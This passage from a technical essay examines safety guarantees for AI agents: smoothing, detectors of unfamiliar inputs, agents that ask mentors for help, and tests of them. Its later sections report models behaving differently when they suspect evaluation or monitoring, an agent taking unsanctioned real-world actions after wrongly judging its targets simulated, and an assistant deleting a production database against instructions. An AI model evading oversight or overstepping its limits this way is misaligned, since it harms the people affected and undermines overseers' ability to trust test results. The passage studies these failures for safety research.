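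Risk also varies smoothly, trivially, if a network never takes the harmful action, because its probability of doing so is zero everywhere. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed ten models in 35 workplace scenarios that offered a harmful way out of a problem, and ran each model 25 times per scenario. Rates of harmful choices differed by 62 percentage points across scenarios, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near zero throughout. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out rare catastrophes. If a model makes no harmful choices in 25 runs of a scenario, its rate there could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. If it makes none in all 875 runs, its average rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

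Designers can also make a network smoother by adding noise, without needing a small constant inside the network. In *randomized smoothing*, a program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes a majority vote. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s, then for any network the probability of each vote changes by at most about 0.4/s per unit of distance that the input moves. The same averaging turned a cliff edge into a slope for the robot with a noisy position sensor.

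This works well for the braking network. With noise of half a meter, a noisy copy falls in the glitch only about 1.6% of the time, even when the obstacle is at exactly 5.3 meters. The network brakes on the other copies, so the majority vote is to brake.

Brau and colleagues name two drawbacks of smoothing: each decision takes many runs of the network, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, which takes still more runs to raise. Smoothing also can't correct a mistake that covers a region of inputs much wider than the noise. Text has no obvious equivalent of a small random nudge. For example, dropping random words from "do not delete the backups" will sometimes drop the "not" and reverse the instruction.

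### Why the average is not enough

Suppose a network behaves identically under 999,999 of a million rewordings of an instruction and causes a catastrophe under the last one. Its behavior changes by only one part in a million on average, even though the change under that last rewording is total. If each step uses a rewording chosen at random, the agent has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within a million steps. Someone searching for the bad rewording may find it in far fewer.

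Brau and colleagues describe how changes to an input that are too small to see or hear can flip the output of a great many trained neural networks. Such changes rarely occur by chance but are fairly easy to find on purpose. Typical behavior near an input is therefore weak evidence about the worst behavior near it. This matters for Plaut and colleagues' theorem for classes of finite Littlestone dimension, which lets an adversary choose every input.

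An average failure rate can still support a guarantee if the adversary's choice of inputs is limited. If the inputs are σ-smooth, an agent that fails only in a region of probability p under the baseline distribution has at most pT/σ expected catastrophes over T steps. For example, if p is one in a billion, σ is 0.01 and T is a million, the bound is 0.1. The bound doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, but it grows with T, and showing by testing alone that p is one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure.

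Rates measured in tests may also not apply to ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues had to redesign their simulations until misbehavior appeared, because the models typically did nothing wrong in the first versions. They took steps to keep this from biasing their comparisons, but the resulting rates describe situations built to provoke failure, so an operator can't use them to estimate how many failures to expect in a year of ordinary use.

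### Long tasks and single tokens

An agent on a long task makes hundreds of decisions, and each one affects what it sees next. Small differences can therefore compound over steps as they can over layers. If every step multiplies a difference by 1.1, the difference is about 117 times as large after 50 steps and 13,800 times as large after 100.

The growth is slower if the only difference is a small chance of choosing differently at each step. Suppose that, given the same history, two wordings of an instruction change the agent's choice with a probability of at most 0.1% per step. Over 200 steps, the two runs can stay identical with a probability of at least about 82%. If they do diverge, nothing limits how different they become. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this happens on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to an entirely different search, while the customer-service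 tasks leave little room for this.

For Liaw and Plaut's agent, committing to a policy could mean handing over the whole task. L must then account for everything that might follow from a small initial difference. The mentored agent can check each step separately, so its 2026 guarantee avoids this problem.

The last source of jumps is the tool call. The scores inside a network may vary smoothly, but the agent has to output one token or another, and the choice can be between "staging", a test copy of a database, and "production", the real one. If the agent samples tokens according to their probabilities, smooth scores give smooth probabilities, and the risk of the wrong token changes gradually. Small risks still add up over many calls. If one call in 10,000 names the wrong database, an agent that makes 100 calls per task will name the wrong one about ten times in 1,000 tasks.

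If the agent always takes the highest-scoring token, its choice is stable where that token leads by a wide margin, but a small change in input can flip the choice where two tokens are nearly tied. Near a tie, the choice can change even when the input stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues set randomness to zero wherever the model allowed it, and their agents still often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another. They point to causes such as rounding errors that depend on how many other requests a server is handling.

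Rabanser and colleagues also cite an incident in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Making the network smoother would not change the effect of a delete command, but operators can change it, for example by having "delete" move data to a store from which they can recover it for a month. A wrong token would then take an hour of work to undo, even if small changes in the network's input still cause jumps in its output.

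## Whether neural-network agents can tell when an input is unfamiliar

Abrupt changes in a network's output don't harm Plaut and colleagues' mentored agent, because the agent asks its mentor before following any proposal that lacks a nearby example. This protection depends on a distance oracle that is never wrong. A real agent would instead have to use a learned detector of unfamiliar inputs, known as an out-of-distribution detector, and these detectors make mistakes.

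### What learned detectors measure

The simplest detector uses the network's own confidence, so the agent asks for help when the probability of its most likely action falls below a threshold. But this probability measures how strongly the network favors one action over the others, which can have little to do with how far the input is from the training data. Suppose a simple braking network was trained on obstacles between 5 and 20 meters away, and its score for braking is 12 minus the distance in meters. At 12 meters, it gives braking and driving on equal probability. If a faulty sensor reports 500 meters, it gives driving on a probability of almost 1, although its training data included no such reading.

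Other detectors use the network's features, which are the numbers it computes from an input before producing the final scores. A nearest-neighbor detector stores the features of known inputs and measures how far a new input's features are from the closest match. This is the most direct imitation of the oracle. Deep SVDD, a common method in the experiments below, trains a separate network to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible, and treats a new input as more unusual the farther it lands from the center.

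An agent with an ensemble of separately trained networks asks for help on inputs where the networks disagree. This resembles the error-free learner, but the agent compares only five or ten rules instead of all the surviving ones. If every network has learned the same shortcut, they all agree and the agent doesn't ask.

Most of these scores also do not depend on the proposed action, although the oracle measures the distance to an example of that same action. A Deep SVDD score, for instance, is the same whether the agent proposes braking or driving on. A nearest-neighbor detector can take the action into account if it stores the examples for each action separately.

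Designers usually set the threshold from training data, for example by flagging anything more unusual than 95% of the training inputs. This causes false alarms on about 5% of familiar inputs, but it doesn't control what share of unfamiliar inputs pass, because the designers have no representative sample of those.

### When two situations share the same features

Training for one task does little to make a network keep information that the task doesn't need. Suppose a car's network receives the distance to an obstacle and the road temperature, but every training drive was in summer, when the temperature made no difference. The network can learn to ignore the temperature. It then computes the same features for an icy road as for a dry one whenever the obstacle is equally far away.

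Every detector that reads only the features gives these two situations the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Local generalization also fails if designers measure distance in these features. The distance between the two situations is then zero, so no value of L can make the right side of the inequality as large as the left side, which is the extra risk of copying a dry-road decision on ice. As with the choice of encoding, someone has to know that temperature matters, but here the sensor recorded the hazard and training discarded it.

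A detector that reads the raw input avoids this loss, but it reacts to every difference, and a dangerous difference may be tiny compared with harmless changes in lighting or background.

### What a missed input costs

A modest error in the measured distance has little effect on the guarantee. If the true distance is never more than three times the reported one, the loss from each mistake is at most 3Lε instead of Lε, and the whole bound triples. An input that is far from every relevant example but looks familiar is more serious, because a single wrong action there can be fatal.

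Let q be the chance that the detector passes a truly distant input as familiar when the default learner's proposal is wrong. Let M be the expected number of wrong proposals. The bound becomes

total expected loss ≤ L × ε × M + q × M.

The second term covers the worst case, in which all the wrong proposals fall on distant inputs and every one the detector misses is fatal. M doesn't change, because the default learner trains only on the random queries, which don't depend on the detector.

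In the running example with 1,024 thresholds and a million steps, M is at most 316. The table extends this example to longer runs, using the theorem's settings for one dimension and L = 1.

| Steps | Wrong proposals, at most | Bound with a perfect oracle | Added to the bound if q is 1% | q that adds only 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 316 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10^8 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
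| 10^12 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The bound shrinks as the run gets longer if the oracle is perfect, but if the detector has a fixed error rate, however small, the bound eventually grows without limit. The theorem then no longer gives a finite guarantee in any of the three senses. Restoring the guarantee requires a detector that improves as the run gets longer.

More random queries would reduce M, but the number needed quickly becomes large. If q is 1 in 10,000, keeping the added term at 0.01 over a million steps takes 100,000 random queries, or one every ten steps. If q is 1 in 1,000, the agent would have to query at every step.

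The table's figures may be too optimistic, because designers are likely to measure the miss rate over all distant inputs rather than only those where the proposal is wrong. Suppose a run contains 10,000 distant inputs, the default learner is wrong on 316 of them, and the detector misses 1%, or 100. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, about three of the misses coincide with wrong proposals. If the learner and the detector share features, all 100 might, since the network that ignores ice produces both the wrong proposal and the score that marks the input as familiar.

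Such a blind spot also lasts, because an agent that doesn't ask stores no new example, and its memory is the same when the next input from that region arrives. Only a random query can correct the default learner. It makes 31,600 random queries in a million steps, so a correction takes about 32 visits to the region on average.

Combining detectors could help a great deal if their errors were independent. Three detectors that each miss 1% of unfamiliar inputs would then all miss only one in a million. But detectors that read the same features could easily miss the same inputs.

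### Agents that ask for help in games

Plaut also coauthored two experimental papers on whether agents ask for help at the right time. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and ran on to the wall. A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the mentor.

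Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of confidence on 1,000 levels. With each one, the agent did better than if it had never asked for help, even when it asked rarely. But it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and hardly ever when the coin appeared in front of it. A threshold that would have made the agent ask on a given percentage of training steps also made it ask on almost exactly the same percentage of test steps, so the agent seems to have been about as confident in the changed levels as in the training levels.

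Deep SVDD outperformed the confidence scores when applied to the agent's features, but only barely when applied to the raw image, where the coin takes up few pixels. Yet an agent that asked the mentor for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly outperformed the confidence scores and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking did well because it brought in the mentor early, before the agent had passed the coin.

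Trinh and colleagues then trained two asking strategies directly on the test levels to find out what was possible. Both did far better than everything else. The strategy that received the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, apparently because it had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. They conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. Trying to read the coin's position directly from the features would give stronger evidence, but the result is what one would expect if training had discarded information about the coin.

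*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. The agent trained alone and had access to the expert only during testing, when the tasks were changed. Its score was the reward it earned minus a penalty for each step the expert took, averaged over a range of penalty sizes.

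No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10, mostly in the video games and robot tasks. Strategies trained with access to the test conditions did substantially better in 10 environments, so, as in CoinRun, much better asking was possible. In 15 environments, these strategies worked better when given the raw observation than when given only the agent's features or action probabilities.

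The tuning depends on information that a designer may not have. Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds in a trial setup, with a poorly trained agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. To make this setup realistic, they needed to know roughly how badly the real agent would do on the test tasks. They also excluded environments where they could not build a close enough match. For tasks with fatal errors, an operator would have to estimate the agent's failure rate without observing its failures.

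These scores average reward over many episodes, so they don't measure q. For a danger that lasts a single step, random asking at a rate of 10% misses 90% of cases, while the million-step example allows one miss in 32,000. Tying with random asking on reward is therefore no evidence that a method comes near the required rate. The results show that help is valuable and that better asking strategies exist, at least for agents that can train in the environment where they will work.

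### Language models that decline to answer

Language models usually use the same kind of threshold to decide when to abstain. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method that adjusts the threshold during use. At each step, an adversary picks a question and the model generates an answer. The program shows the answer if its confidence score meets the current threshold, and otherwise replies "I don't know". The user then gives a thumbs up or down, and the program adjusts the weight it gives each candidate threshold.

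One piece of feedback can help evaluate many thresholds. If an answer scored 0.7 and turned out to be wrong, every threshold up to 0.7 would have let it through. With 1,000 thresholds, using this fact lowers the regret bound by a factor of about 32.

Lee and colleagues tested a method that can decline to answer, using GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.1. They tested it on two collections of trivia and search questions and on conversations between two programs, including cases where the questions changed over time or came from an adversary. The method kept the share of wrong answers among those it gave near the chosen target, while still answering a competitive share of questions.

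However, the guarantee concerns the rate of wrong answers. With a target of 5% and a million answered questions, it allows 50,000 wrong answers plus an excess on the order of the square root of the number of questions, or 1,000. Lowering the target to one in 100 million removes almost all of the 50,000 but leaves the 1,000. The program also learns by trial and error, because it has to let wrong answers through to learn that its threshold is too low.

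The guarantee also doesn't show that the confidence score can recognize unfamiliar questions. It holds for any score, because a model with a useless one can still meet the target by abstaining most of the time. A better score lets the model answer more questions while still meeting the target. Similarly, a better detector would let an agent query its mentor less often, but only if the agent could safely learn from its errors.

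### Models that suspect a test

Tests of when a model asks for help assume that it would behave the same way in real use, but recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The same article reports an OpenAI finding that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know they are being monitored.

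Anthropic's tests from November 2026 go further by looking for an effect on the model's behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's suspicion of a test was connected to a concrete choice. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the suspicion made behavior better or worse, or by how much.

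An evaluator would normally call a test and a real task similar if their instructions, files and tools match. A model may detect a detail that the evaluator ignored, such as an implausible company name, and act differently because of it. Its behavior then changes abruptly between two inputs that are close by the evaluator's distance measure.

A test can greatly understate a model's failure rate if the model is more cautious when it suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of dangerous test episodes and always asks when it does, and that it fails to ask in 0.1% of all these episodes. The failures all come from the other 4%, so the model fails to ask in 2.5% of those. If it were never suspicious in real use, its failure rate in dangerous episodes would be 25 times the rate measured in the test.

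The published figures don't show that this happens. A model may consider whether a situation is a test without believing that it is, or believe it and still behave as usual. The 96% also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because that depends on how often it has the same suspicion during real work. If that rate were 90%, for example, the suspicion would be almost no evidence of a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of the evaluation.

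A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't affect local generalization, which concerns the mentor's actions and their consequences. Its effect on the agent depends on how the agent decides when to ask for help. If the model itself decides, it may ask more readily in tests. If a detector decides from the model's features, and those features partly encode the suspicion, real inputs may look far from the examples stored during testing. The agent would then ask too often, which is a safe error.

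The dangerous error is mistaking a real situation for a test. In a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. A detector that relied on such a judgment would classify a real person as similar to the harmless examples.

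They also found that the model often attacked even where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So recognizing a dangerous situation is not enough unless it makes the agent stop and ask. Other companies' models gave similar results. The investigators therefore advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

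Sometimes the input itself is misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the open internet. A detector that read only those instructions could not have distinguished these cases from a real simulation, because the instructions did not reveal the connection. The cases were hard to find even afterward, and a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four, partly because it missed a set of transcripts with internet access.

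### Measuring whether asking works

The most useful measure is how often an agent acts without asking when its action is dangerous. This rate combines the errors of the learner and the detector, so it includes cases where both fail on the same input. Researchers would fix the threshold in advance and compare the agent with one that asks equally often but at random. To show with 95% confidence that q is at most 1 in 32,000, they would need about 95,000 independent cases in which the input is distant and the proposal is wrong, with no misses.

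These cases should be chosen by people who know the hazards, not by the detector. Pairs that differ only in one hazard are especially informative, such as the same road with and without ice, or the same exercise with and without a live connection. For each pair, researchers can also train a small program to predict from the network's features whether the hazard is present. If the program fails even with thousands of labeled examples, changing the detector's threshold is unlikely to help, and the agent probably needs another sensor or different training.

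Testing at one run length is also not enough, because the required miss rate q falls as the horizon T grows. In the table's example, M grows like the fourth root of T, so q has to fall faster than M grows. Researchers could run the same agent for ten thousand, a hundred thousand and a million steps and check whether the expected number of dangerous actions it takes without asking goes down per run.

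To account for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, evaluators need to measure how often that suspicion arises during ordinary work, and whether the model asks for help equally often with and without it when the danger is the same. Some of the evidence has to come from real use. The mentored agent's random queries already provide an audit, because each query on a familiar input checks a decision the agent would otherwise have made alone.

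That audit is too small to certify safety by itself. Even if all 31,600 random queries in a million steps fell on inputs the agent classified as familiar, and the mentor agreed every time, the 95% confidence upper bound on the agent's wrong actions over the run would be about 95. If any of those actions could be fatal, reducing that bound to 0.01 would take about 300 million audited decisions, which is 300 times as many as the run contains.
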